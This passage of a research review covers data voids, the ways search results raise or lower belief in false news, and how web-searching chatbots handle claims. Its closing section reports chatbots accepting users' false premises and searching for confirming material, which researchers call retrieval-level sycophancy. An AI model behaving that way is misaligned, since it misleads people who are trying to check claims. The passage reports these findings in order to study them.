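Dropping the adjective does not necessarily solve the problem. A search for "famine" brings up reliable pages about hunger, but those pages may not mention the supposed plan, and the reader may conclude that the article was right about the shortages and therefore probably right about the rest. The source-quality score cannot detect this because it rates the site, not whether the page addresses the claim. Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they are working on measures that compare the claims in the results with those in the article. A better query would name the accusation in words that a sceptic might also use, such as "famine planned by government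 fact check", though these studies did not test such queries.

The percentages for this article also probably describe only a few dozen searches, since the logs contain 930 searches about 17 false articles, an average of about 55 each. The researchers picked this article because it illustrates the theory well. It shows how a void can work, but the comparison of copied with other queries across all 17 articles is better evidence that the problem is general.

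### Who pastes in the headline

Aslett and colleagues considered two reasons why some people got worse results than others. One was digital literacy, or how well people understand and use the internet, which participants rated for themselves. The other was politics, since people might choose words that suit their views, or Google might tailor results to them.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points less likely to paste in the headline or address (p = 0.016), a considerable difference given that only 9% of queries did this. People with lower scores were also more likely to see unreliable sites. The evidence that politics mattered was weaker. People whose ideology matched the article's slant more closely, by one standard deviation, were 3.7 points more likely to see an unreliable site (p = 0.083). The researchers found no significant evidence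 that poor results affected belief differently in people who shared the article's politics.

The 9% is probably a low estimate for the public, because the plug-in captured results more often from people with higher digital literacy, who are the least inclined to paste. This pattern doesn't show that lessons in digital literacy would change the habit, since people who rate themselves highly may differ in education, patience or suspicion as well as in skill.

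### Did the pages cause the belief?

The rise in belief in study 5 was concentrated among people with poor search results. When at least a tenth of their links came from unreliable sites, searchers believed false articles about 0.29 standard deviations more than the comparison group did (p = 0.0035). When all the links came from sites scoring above 85, the difference was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations, p = 0.93). These two groups cover only about 42% of the search group's ratings, so the researchers also divided all the ratings into quarters by the average score of the results. Belief was higher than in the comparison group only in the two lower quarters.

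The researchers did not assign the quality of the results at random, so this does not prove that bad pages persuade people. Statisticians call quality a "post-treatment" variable here because it came after the random assignment and depended partly on what each person typed. Splitting people by it undoes the benefit of random assignment.

An invented example shows how misleading the split could be. Suppose half of all participants are trusting and believe a certain false story 45% of the time, while the other half are sceptical and believe it 25% of the time. The trusting ones paste in the headline and get bad pages, and the sceptical ones rephrase it and get good pages, but the pages have no effect on anyone's belief. The comparison group contains both kinds of people, so it believes the story 35% of the time. Compared with that group, bad pages seem to raise belief by 10 points and good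 pages seem to lower it by 10.

Sorting of this kind can't explain everything in study 5. In the invented example, the search group as a whole believes the story as often as the comparison group, because dividing a group into parts does not change its average. In the real study, the search group as a whole believed false articles more often. Unless the heavy drop-out from the search group produced that gap, searching increased belief, most likely because of poor pages. The comparisons were also made within each article, so they can't be explained by more convincing stories having worse search results. The logs don't separate how much of the gap between people with good and bad results is due to the pages and how much to the people.

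### What believers and doubters typed

Elsweiler and colleagues examined the queries in the same logs more closely. They used 765 queries from people who had reached a clear verdict on a false article, 411 from people who correctly rejected it and 354 from people who believed it.

People who rejected the article made more queries on average than people who believed it (1.82 against 1.53), and later queries tended to return somewhat better sites (a correlation of 0.15). The average source-quality score was 87.3 for people who rejected the article and 82.9 for people who believed it. Both are far above the cut-off of 60, so believers probably saw one or two bad links among several respectable ones, rather than mostly low-quality results.

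The team also measured how much each query overlapped with the headline, using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The overlap stayed high from one query to the next among people who ended up believing the article, but started lower and fell among those who rejected it.

This finding is useful, but the measure counts all words equally. The famine headline has 18 different words, and the query "engineered famine" shares two of them. Its overlap is therefore only 2/18, or about 0.11, even though it is the query most likely to lead into a data void. Someone who pasted in ten harmless words from the headline would score much higher. Advice to "use your own words" has the same weakness, because a reader can follow it and still keep the distinctive phrase.

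The reanalysis also compares people who chose their own queries, so differences between trusting and sceptical people could again explain the result. People who doubt a story have a reason to keep searching and to try other words, so their extra queries may result from doubt rather than cause it. A record of which links people clicked might have helped to separate these explanations, but the logs don't contain one.

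### Voids that closed

To remove human choice, Elsweiler and colleagues ran the simulated searches mentioned earlier, in which a language model, Llama 3, wrote the queries. It wrote queries of about three to five words for the 17 false articles from study 5. Before its first query, it read the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. It then wrote up to four follow-up queries based on the titles and snippets of the previous results and, in half of the set-ups, the opening paragraphs of the top two pages. The team ran each of the six set-ups ten times.

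The strategies hardly differed. First queries based on the headline and first paragraph returned sites averaging 95.3 out of 100, compared with 94.6 for the headline alone and 94.1 for the full text. Only the gap between the highest and lowest was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a reader would not notice a difference of about one point. The team suggests that first paragraphs use more neutral language and that the misleading phrases come later. This may be true, but such a small difference is weak evidence for it.

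All three averages are well above those in the original logs, so the voids around these articles had largely closed by the time of the simulation. Later fact-checks can't explain the improvement, since the team had removed every page dated after the article. If Elsweiler and colleagues are right that publishers deleted many false articles and search engines pushed others down, those changes closed the voids without anyone adding good pages. Part of the improvement may also come from the queries, which shared few words with the headlines (average overlap of 0.08 to 0.12).

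Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that taking down bad pages would not work, because without good content to replace them, new bad content could easily surface. The two views are compatible if the outcome depends on whether anyone is still trying to get bad content into the search results. Nobody has much reason to keep an old famine scare there, while white nationalists have kept promoting their crime phrases for years.

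In the simulated results, the average source-quality score rose from the top of the page towards the tenth result, so the most reputable sites often did not appear first. Tripodi's interviewee, who usually read the first three to five articles, would have missed some of the better sources.

### Advice on the results page

Elsweiler and colleagues turned these patterns into four search tips and tested them on 200 Americans. Each person saw one false article beside a search tool based on Bing. Four of the five groups also saw a tip above the search results saying that users who did a certain thing were "far more successful at detecting fake news".

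| Tip | Average source-quality score of results | Queries per person | Correctly called the article fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 1.27 | 60.0% |
| Read the first paragraph fully before searching | 90.3 | 1.47 | 57.1% |
| Use your own words | 90.8 | 1.37 | 55.1% |
| Make several queries | 91.3 | 1.42 | 51.3% |
| Read all the search results before writing a query | 91.9 | 1.47 | 77.8% |

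The team had registered one prediction, that the tips would lead to results from better sites, but they did not (p = 0.93). The scores were already about 90 without any tip, which left little room for improvement.

The 77.8% in the last row stands out, but the researchers did not test it for significance, because they had not planned to and did not want to hunt for a positive result among many comparisons. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the 18-point gap over people who got no tip is roughly 20 points. The gap could therefore be chance, especially since this is the best result of four tips. The other three groups did worse than people who got no tip, and the average over all four is 60.3%, almost exactly the same as without a tip. A proper test of the "read all" tip would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap this large. It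 would be cheap to run, and the tip is plausible enough to be worth testing.

The experiment gives more evidence about whether people follow advice than about whether the advice is good. People who were told to make several queries made 1.42 on average, compared with 1.27 for people who got no tip. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that many participants trusted their own judgement and thought they did not need the help. The "read all" tip was meant to improve second queries, but many people never made one. The researchers suspect that the tip worked by getting people to look at more of the page.

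Participants whose queries had less in common with the headline got better search results (a correlation of −0.26), as in the earlier logs. But about 31% of participants believed the false article even though their results came mostly from reputable sites. Good sources are evidently not enough if people don't open them or if they don't address the claim.

All the articles in this test were false, as were those in the reanalysis and the simulation. Elsweiler and colleagues note that copying words from a true article may help, since it should lead to other reports of the same facts. Someone who doesn't know whether a story is true can't choose a search strategy based on its truth, so a full test of any search tip has to include true stories.

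### What search engines have done

Search engines differ in what they return for risky queries. In March and May 2021, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues used automated browsers to search for six terms, including "flat earth", "qanon" and "9/11", on five search engines from Ohio, California and London (*Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, 2021). Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex consistently showed pages that promoted conspiracy theories among their top results, but Google did not. Many reliable pages discuss the shape of the Earth, so these are not data voids in the strict sense, and the difference must come largely from ranking. Study 5 recorded only Google results, and people who use other search engines may do worse.

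Some responses to data voids leave the ranking software unchanged. Bing limited its search suggestions for "Jews are…", which had included hateful completions. Golebiewski and boyd held events where comedians, civil society groups and others who make online content helped fill particular voids. Google also took up the problem but called it an "information gap", which boyd attributes to a wish to avoid a term that a Microsoft employee had coined.

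Google's most direct response to searchers is a set of three warning banners. One appears when nothing matches the query well, one when results are changing quickly, and one when Google's systems have little confidence in the overall quality of the results. The last banner warns that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

The main test of how Google uses warning banners is an audit by Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that linked to a search, which is one way people send others into data voids, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, but nearly all of these were the "no good match" type. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first round, or about one in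 4,700, for even fewer in the second, and for none in the third.

To see how many banners were missing, the researchers rated each results page by the average quality of its sites on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any page at or below 0.5 as low-quality. In the first round, 0.83% of queries returned such a page, and Google put its low-quality banner on only 0.45% of those pages, roughly 50 out of 11,600. Most of Google's banners were on pages above the cut-off. The researchers also trained a model on Google's own banners and used it to look for similar pages, which yielded 29 to 58 times as many voids as Google had flagged. Both methods depend on where the researchers put the threshold. Google may have set its own very cautiously to avoid putting warnings on decent results.

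The banners were also unstable. In June 2024 the team searched for the 301 queries again, 73 times, a little over four hours apart. The banner appeared every time for 40 of them, never for 166, and on and off for 90 (the other five returned no results). From one search to the next, about 3% of the queries with a banner lost it. Changes in the search results explain some of this, but the researchers could not find a rule that explained all of it. Someone searching in the afternoon might not see a warning that appeared for the same query that morning, and would be wrong to take its absence as a sign that the results are sound.

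Google lets users restrict a search to one website by adding "site:" and the address. The low-quality banner never appeared on these searches, even when the site was Natural News, which has a quality score of zero. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google may want to respect the choice of a person who asks for a particular site. But the queries in the audit came from links that people shared on social media, and someone who clicks on one may not notice that the search is limited to a source somebody else chose.

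Other researchers have found that warnings on search results generally help people judge poor or biased results, although notices that a source's reputation is unknown may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. Nobody has published evidence on whether Google's low-quality banner changed what people believed. The banner stopped appearing in the audit's searches around August 2024, about three months before the US presidential election. The average quality of the results had barely changed, from 0.78 in the first round to 0.79 in the third, and many queries that had once triggered the warning still returned poor pages without it.

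## How search results change a reader's mind, for better or worse

A reader who finds the same claim on five websites has good reason to believe it more, as long as the sites did not copy it from each other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts numbers on this. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

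new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts out 30% sure of a claim, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The reader then opens five pages that all repeat the claim, and each page is twice as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. If five writers looked into the matter separately, each page doubles the odds, which rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, to 13.7, a probability of about 93%. If all five pages copied one story, they count as a single piece of evidence, so the odds double only once, to 0.86, and the reader should be about 46% sure. With two separate accounts among the five pages, the reader should be 63% sure, and with three, 77%.

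Suppose a reader who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true finds five pages that repeat it, but can't tell whether the pages are independent. Agreement is itself a sign of copying, so the reader's confidence should end up below 70%, roughly the midpoint between the right answers for copied and independent pages. If a page would carry the claim 40% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, five separate writers would all carry a true claim only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), while five copies would all carry it 40% of the time. A reader who thought copying and independence equally likely beforehand should end at 47%, and one who was 90% sure that the pages were independent should end at just 51%. These results depend on the assumed rates. If a page would carry a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 45% of the time, the first reader should end at 58%.

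A lack of coverage is also evidence. Suppose reliable outlets would ignore a story 20% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The reader who gave the story a 46% chance of being true would then lower that to 16% after finding no coverage. But on the day a story appears, those outlets might have no coverage 80% of the time if it were true and 95% of the time if it were false, so the reader would only go down to 42%. This makes a new claim hard to check even for someone who reasons perfectly.

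### Repetition and the feeling of having found it oneself

Repetition can raise belief in a claim even when readers don't reason about its sources. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, now called the illusory truth effect. Searching for a false headline tends to show it several times on one screen. In a setting closer to search, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to online content with a similar slant can increasingly shift opinions and voting preferences. Such content may also bring new arguments each time, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

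People may also trust a page more because they found it themselves. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research suggesting that people are easier to influence when they feel in control of an online system. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in verification searches. In the paper's own experiments, the search results changed people's minds even though everyone got the same fixed query, so a search can persuade people who didn't choose its words. Participants did choose which pages to open, though. A direct test would let half the participants search and give the other half the same pages.

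### When researchers choose the pages

In the fifth *Nature* experiment, people who got poor search results believed false articles more often, but they had typed their own queries, so part of the difference may come from the people rather than the results. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results* by choosing the pages themselves and deciding at random who saw which.

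Sixty students at the University of Waterloo in Canada judged ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. They said whether each one helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane Reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five of the treatments worked and five did not, so "inconclusive" was always wrong.

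For two treatments, each student answered without any search results. For the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results to open and read, but could not search again. Either eight of the ten results were correct and two were wrong, or the other way round. The researchers put the highest-ranked correct result in either first or third place. They rotated treatments and conditions so that each treatment appeared equally often in every condition.

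| Results shown | Correct answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Eight wrong, highest correct page third | 23% | 41% |
| Eight wrong, highest correct page first | 23% | 35% |
| Eight correct, highest correct page third | 59% | 13% |
| Eight correct, highest correct page first | 70% | 6% |

Mostly wrong search results cut students' average accuracy from 43% to 23%, and mostly correct results raised it to 65%. Students were randomly assigned to the results they saw, so the results caused both changes. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right a third of the time, so students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than chance. None of the 24 students who saw mostly wrong pages about cinnamon and diabetes answered that question correctly.

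Two of the ten pages were always correct, and in half the cases one of them was at the top, but the students mostly went with the majority. By the arithmetic above, that would be reasonable if the eight wrong pages were independent of one another, but the students had little way of knowing whether they were.

When the search results were mostly wrong, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the other students (p = 0.04). They still did no better than people who had seen no results.

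The researchers chose the eight-to-two split to resemble real results, citing an analysis of a major search engine in which about 81% of the top ten results for queries about a treatment said that it helped. Students also leaned towards "helps", so someone looking up a useless treatment may face one-sided results while hoping for good news. But the participants were students who only pretended to have a health question. Someone with a real illness might read more carefully, or more hopefully.

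Obviously bad pages do much less harm. In three online experiments, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*) showed 3,196 Americans mock search results for queries about COVID-19. In most conditions, one of the top three results was false. Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, and on a five-point scale people trusted it 1.56 points less than accurate results. The false result also did not lower their trust in the accurate result just below it.

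The two studies are consistent if the effect of search results depends on whether readers can spot a bad page. Williams-Ceci and colleagues chose false results that test readers had easily recognised, such as extreme claims about vaccines on social media, and 85% of the participants in their first experiment supported vaccination. In the Waterloo study, the wrong pages were ordinary web pages about ordinary treatments, and they made up most of the results. A popular false news story from an unfamiliar site is probably more like the Waterloo pages.

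### The same pages in a different order

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran an experiment in which only the order of search results varied. Their 2015 paper is reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Participants used a mock search engine called Kadoodle to learn about the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, spread over five screens. One group saw the pages most favourable to Julia Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Tony Abbott first, and a comparison group saw an order that favoured neither.

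Three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego, and a fourth had 2,100 from all 50 US states. In the fourth, one group saw pro-Gillard search results first and another saw pro-Abbott results first. Before searching, 45% of each group said they would vote for Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of the Gillard-first group and 33% of the Abbott-first group said so. In the comparison group, Gillard's share rose from 48% to 54%.

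Among the 1,400 people who saw a slanted order, the number who would vote for the candidate whose pages came first rose from 701 before the search to 961 after it. Epstein and Robertson report this as a shift of 37.1%, because they divide the increase by the number before the search. In percentage points, the shift is 18.6. The shifts in the three small experiments, 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%, are also relative to the number before the search.

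Most participants had barely heard of the candidates, and those who knew them fairly well shifted less (19.3%) than those who did not (38.7%). Epstein, Robertson and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the week or so before the 2015 British election, with participants who knew at least one candidate, David Cameron, moderately well. They still found a shift of 39.0%, although most participants were Americans who could not vote in the election.

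Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic they were given. Slanting the order of the search results shifted opinions by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous (about 13 percentage points), 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. These results are useful for understanding searches, but a preference between candidates or points of view differs from belief in a false story, because some pages can settle whether a story is true and nobody can look up which candidate is better.

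Epstein's group thinks the order of search results persuades people because they learn to trust the top result. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in the same series, compares this to conditioning. Most searches are for simple facts, such as a state's capital, and the top result nearly always has the right answer, so people come to trust it on questions with no simple answer too. According to Epstein's testimony, slanted results had less effect in an experiment that first put the answers to simple questions at random places in the list.

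Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more directly whether people trust a result more because of its rank. They randomised the order of the accurate results and asked people how much they trusted particular ones. With each step down the page, the odds of a click fell by about 16%, but trust did not change. They also argue that Epstein and Robertson misread a well-known earlier study, which showed that people trust Google to put relevant results first, not that they trust the information in those results more.

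The simplest explanation that fits both sets of experiments is that the order of results decides what people read. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, people spent most of their time on the first screen of results. Someone who opens the top five of 30 pages sorted by slant will see five that agree and may never reach the ones that disagree. Those pages could influence the reader even if their high rank didn't make them more trusted. The habit of trusting top results may also matter, because the Williams-Ceci participants rated results without reading the full pages.

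This account also fits an experiment in which Epstein, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 3,600 participants to see no warning, a banner naming the candidate the search ranking favoured, or the banner plus a label on every result. The shift towards that candidate fell from 39.0% with no warning to 22.1% with the banner and 13.8% with the banner and labels. People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect.

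Noticing the slant without a warning did not protect people from it. Among those who got no warning, the 8% who showed signs of noticing shifted by 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the rest. Noticing was not randomly assigned, so the people who noticed may have shifted more because they had read more of the slanted pages.

Another experiment in the series put an answer box above the slanted results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports a shift of 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But people with the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. An answer box may leave readers with less to compare the answer against, even when it doesn't shift their views further.

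### Searches that lowered belief in a false claim

The best evidence that searching can correct a false belief comes from Japan. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) used the claim that more than 20% of people on welfare there are Zainichi Koreans, who are long-term Korean residents of Japan. The real figure is about 1.7%. The researchers randomly assigned people to spend five to ten minutes searching for information on either this claim or an unrelated one about online shopping.

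Among the 510 people who finished the first experiment, 25.6% of those who had searched for the claim believed it, compared with 37.9% of the comparison group. About half the participants dropped out, but in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. In a second experiment with 2,189 people, the effect was smaller, with belief falling from 42.6% to 35.7%.

Searching weakened the belief among people who disliked South Korea, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen the belief in this group because they were inclined to hold it. In the first experiment, 26.4% of the people in this group who searched believed the claim, compared with 50.1% of those who were in the comparison group. Among people who felt warmer towards South Korea, searching made little difference (24.9% compared with 23.1%). In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to look for information that was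 as agreeable as possible, yet belief in that group fell by 14.7 points, the largest drop of all. People may have taken "agreeable" to mean something other than "in line with my own opinion", and the researchers acknowledge that no established method exists for giving people such a goal.

Most participants named a neutral, factual page as the most informative one they had found. Those who named a page hostile to Zainichi Koreans were more likely to have adopted the false belief than to have dropped it. The second finding is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the Waterloo experiment.

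In both experiments, searching for the claim also made people feel slightly colder towards Zainichi Koreans, by about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that even a page that debunks a slur repeats it, and that the bad impression outlasts the correction. A reader could learn the right number and still think less of Zainichi Koreans.

Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, also found improvement after searching, though with a weaker design. In November 2021 they showed 106 people in Zurich one of three misleading videos about COVID-19 vaccines, then asked them to look up the content online for as long as they liked. The searches lasted 17 minutes on average, and an eye tracker recorded what people read. On a five-point scale, credibility ratings fell from 2.2 to 1.9 for the video's content and from 2.3 to 1.9 for its speaker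 (n = 104, p < 0.001 for both).

Only about 8% of the pages people read contained completely false information, and a similar share contained half-truths. Careful queries don't explain this, since about 41% of the queries that mentioned vaccination were negative, asking about deaths or side effects for example, and the results were still mostly neutral. Many participants also read laterally without being asked to, by looking up the people in the videos.

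The study had no group that watched a video but did not search. Ratings might have fallen anyway, because people had 17 minutes to think or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Participants also found the videos rather unconvincing from the start, and 87% of them were vaccinated.

The most mixed results came from students in Italy and Switzerland. In *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023) showed them six headlines, three true and three false, and asked them before and after an online search how likely each was to be accurate. After the search, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 88% for the true headlines but fell from 96% to 80% for the false ones.

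Searching made students much better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though it also led them to believe more of the false ones. Before searching, they rated 19% of true headlines and 4% of false ones as likely, a gap of 15 percentage points. After searching, they rated 88% and 20% as likely, a gap of 68 points. The students had started out doubting nearly everything, understandably, since one of the true headlines was about prisoners tortured with the children's song "Baby Shark". This left them far more room to improve on the true headlines than on the false ones.

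The researchers report that the change for false headlines was not statistically significant (p = 0.79), but they tested ratings on a four-point scale rather than the share of correct answers. The 183 students made 581 checks in all, so if about half were of false headlines, a fall from 96% to 80% correct is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. Most of the fall probably came from the headline about coconut oil and COVID-19, the only false one with a significant drop on its own. The researchers did not compare students who searched with students who did not. On average, only 39% of the students who answered the questions about a headline searched for it, and the analysis leaves out the rest.

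### Lessons in lateral reading

None of these participants had been trained to check a claim. Sam Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues, of the Stanford group that wrote many of the lateral reading lessons, tested the lessons in an urban district's high schools (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2022). Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons in a government course, and the researchers compared these students with similar students in ordinary classes, 499 in all. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. In a smaller study, *Lateral Reading* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues added the lessons to an online college nutrition course. The 87 students were more likely to leave a page and look up its source after the lessons than before.

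These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own lessons, and the high school study matched classes instead of assigning students at random. More importantly, the tests measured how well students judge sources, not whether students who search for a false news story on the day it appears end up believing it less.

Looking up the website should still help somewhat, because even in a data void, where there may be no other coverage of the claim, somebody has often written about the site. A reader who learns that a site regularly prints invented stories should treat its report as weak evidence. In the example that began at 30%, suppose each page were only 1.1 times as likely to carry the claim if it were true as if it were false. Five such pages would raise the reader's belief to just 41%, even if the writers had worked independently.

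### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can show for certain which difference matters.

| Study | Claims people checked | Pages that could settle the matter | Comparison without a search for the claim | Belief in false claims after searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five *Nature* experiments | Popular articles, mostly a few days old | Often few | Separate group in two, same people earlier in three | Higher |
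| Kobayashi and colleagues | One widely shared statistic | Official figures | Separate group | Lower |
| Kessler and Humprecht | Videos up to six months old | Many, including fact-checks | None | Videos less credible |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Three false headlines | Probably varied by headline | None | Higher, from a very low start |

The most convincing explanation is that the effect of searching depends on whether the results include good pages about the claim itself. This is the only condition that researchers have varied at random, and in the Waterloo experiment, searching made people's judgments less accurate without such pages and more accurate with them. The Japanese claim was easy to check because it gave a number that the government publishes.

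The age of a claim and the amount of coverage seem to matter mainly because they make it more likely that some page answers the claim. Age alone made little difference in the *Nature* experiments, and time does not help if nobody writes a correction. Even a heavily covered subject can lack a page that answers a new, unusual claim. Searching raised belief in false articles about COVID-19 in the fourth *Nature* experiment, while in Zurich people who looked up videos about COVID-19 vaccines trusted the videos less. The videos had well-known speakers and repeated familiar accusations, which fact-checkers and reporters had already covered.

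The answer options may explain some of the gap. The *Nature* participants could answer that they could not tell, and many of those persuaded by searching had probably been undecided. Kobayashi and colleagues offered only "true" and "false", so someone with no idea had to guess, and finding the official figure replaced that guess with a correct answer. Kessler and Humprecht asked how credible a speaker was, and viewers can find a speaker less credible without changing their beliefs about vaccines.

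The Zurich and student studies had no comparison group, but that can't explain the whole disagreement, because the Japanese experiments got the opposite result from two of the *Nature* experiments even though all of them assigned people at random. The Japanese researchers tested only one false claim, about one minority, and no true claims. Their experiments show that searching can lower belief in a false claim by 7 to 12 points when the answer can be found, but they don't show how often it can be found.

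## What a web-searching chatbot does when reliable pages are scarce

The Japanese participants who looked up the welfare claim could correct their belief because the government publishes the real figure and they could read it themselves. Someone who asks a web-searching chatbot depends on the software to find such a page and report it correctly. The software determines whether to search, writes the queries, picks and weighs the pages, and writes one answer. A user's loaded wording or a shortage of reliable pages can affect each step, and the user usually sees only the answer.

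### Deciding whether to search

A chatbot with a search tool doesn't always use it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues, in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled chatbots. Google's Gemini fetched nothing from the web for 34% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched nothing for 24%. Without a search, the model can answer only from what it learned in training, which can't include a story that broke this morning.

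Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search helps with fresh news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had a language model write 150 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports in six languages. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions. With search on, the chatbots averaged 88.1% accuracy, and the best reached 95.6%. On questions about the United States and Canada, switching search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51% to 61% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing, because many new stories concern people and disputes that the models already know about.

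These scores are probably higher than users would see. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the answer options and let the chatbots reply freely.

A chatbot's training data may already contain a correction of an older false story. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left the user unable to tell whether it was true in 16%. They rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked but only 76% of the others. Fact-checks may not account for all of that difference, since fact-checkers probably choose the stories that spread furthest, which reporters also cover.

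People who use a search engine know that a search took place, and they can often see how old the results are. A chatbot's answer can read the same whether or not it searched the web. Missing links aren't a reliable sign that it didn't search, since Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers in a study by Strauss and colleagues.

### Turning a question into queries

Suzgun and colleagues think that a chatbot often treats the user's version of events as fact and then searches for material that fits it, which they call sycophancy "at the retrieval level". The chatbot could instead improve on a person who pastes a headline into a search engine by searching for a neutral version of the question.

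This is based on a test with false-premise questions. Over four days, researchers took real news stories and changed one detail in each question. One question asked about the make-up of the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the BBC article had described the nine victims. One answer option applied the article's description of the victims to the survivors, and another was "insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% to 70% of these right.

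The researchers also checked whether each chatbot flagged or corrected the error anywhere in its reasoning. Each chatbot was asked 100 questions, and the difference between the number of errors it spotted and the number of questions it answered correctly is the smallest possible number of questions on which it did one but not the other.

| Chatbot | Spotted the false premise | Answered correctly | Smallest possible mismatch |
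|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 | 25 spotted but answered wrongly |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 | 32 spotted but answered wrongly |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 | 11 answered correctly without spotting it |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 | 17 spotted but answered wrongly |

Grok 4 did well because its searches often found the true facts. A model with the true facts can rule out all the offered details, even if it never points out that the question was wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often detected the error but then failed to find the right information or picked a wrong option anyway.

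The answer format probably explains some of the wrong answers too. Another question asked what percentage of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53%, but the figure came from a different organisation. The researchers marked a response correct only if the model declined to answer, so a model that noticed the mix-up and still chose 53% got no credit. In an ordinary conversation, "it's 53%, but that figure comes from another organisation" would be a good reply.

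For someone checking a claim, it matters more that the chatbot spots the false premise than that it chooses the right option, because the user is then warned that something is wrong with the claim even if the chatbot gets a detail wrong. But the researchers looked for this warning in the model's reasoning, which many users never read, so fewer people may see it than the table suggests.

The test was small and in English only, and the researchers treat its results as suggestive. It also used subtle errors in true stories. Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), where the false premises were entirely invented events.

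Loaded wording can also change which sources a chatbot cites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, analysed 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to leading questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. The 18% figure is more relevant here, because people who demand such material are not really checking a claim.

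Another audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), found that wording made hardly any difference. The researchers put 100 claims to four chatbots, phrased either as a fact-checker or as a believer would ask. When a believer asked, the share of citations that went to reliable sites fell from 73% to 70% for GPT-5 and stayed at 86% for Perplexity. But the researchers took all 100 claims from fact-checking articles, so reliable pages existed for each one. Wording may matter more for claims that nobody has checked.

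### The same question in loaded words on Google

In January 2026, researchers in Australia tested how the wording of a search affects Google's AI Overviews. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, describes a week of searches about two theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft ("chemtrails") are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. For each theory, the team used both ordinary queries and queries containing words a believer might choose, such as "15 minute city segregation".

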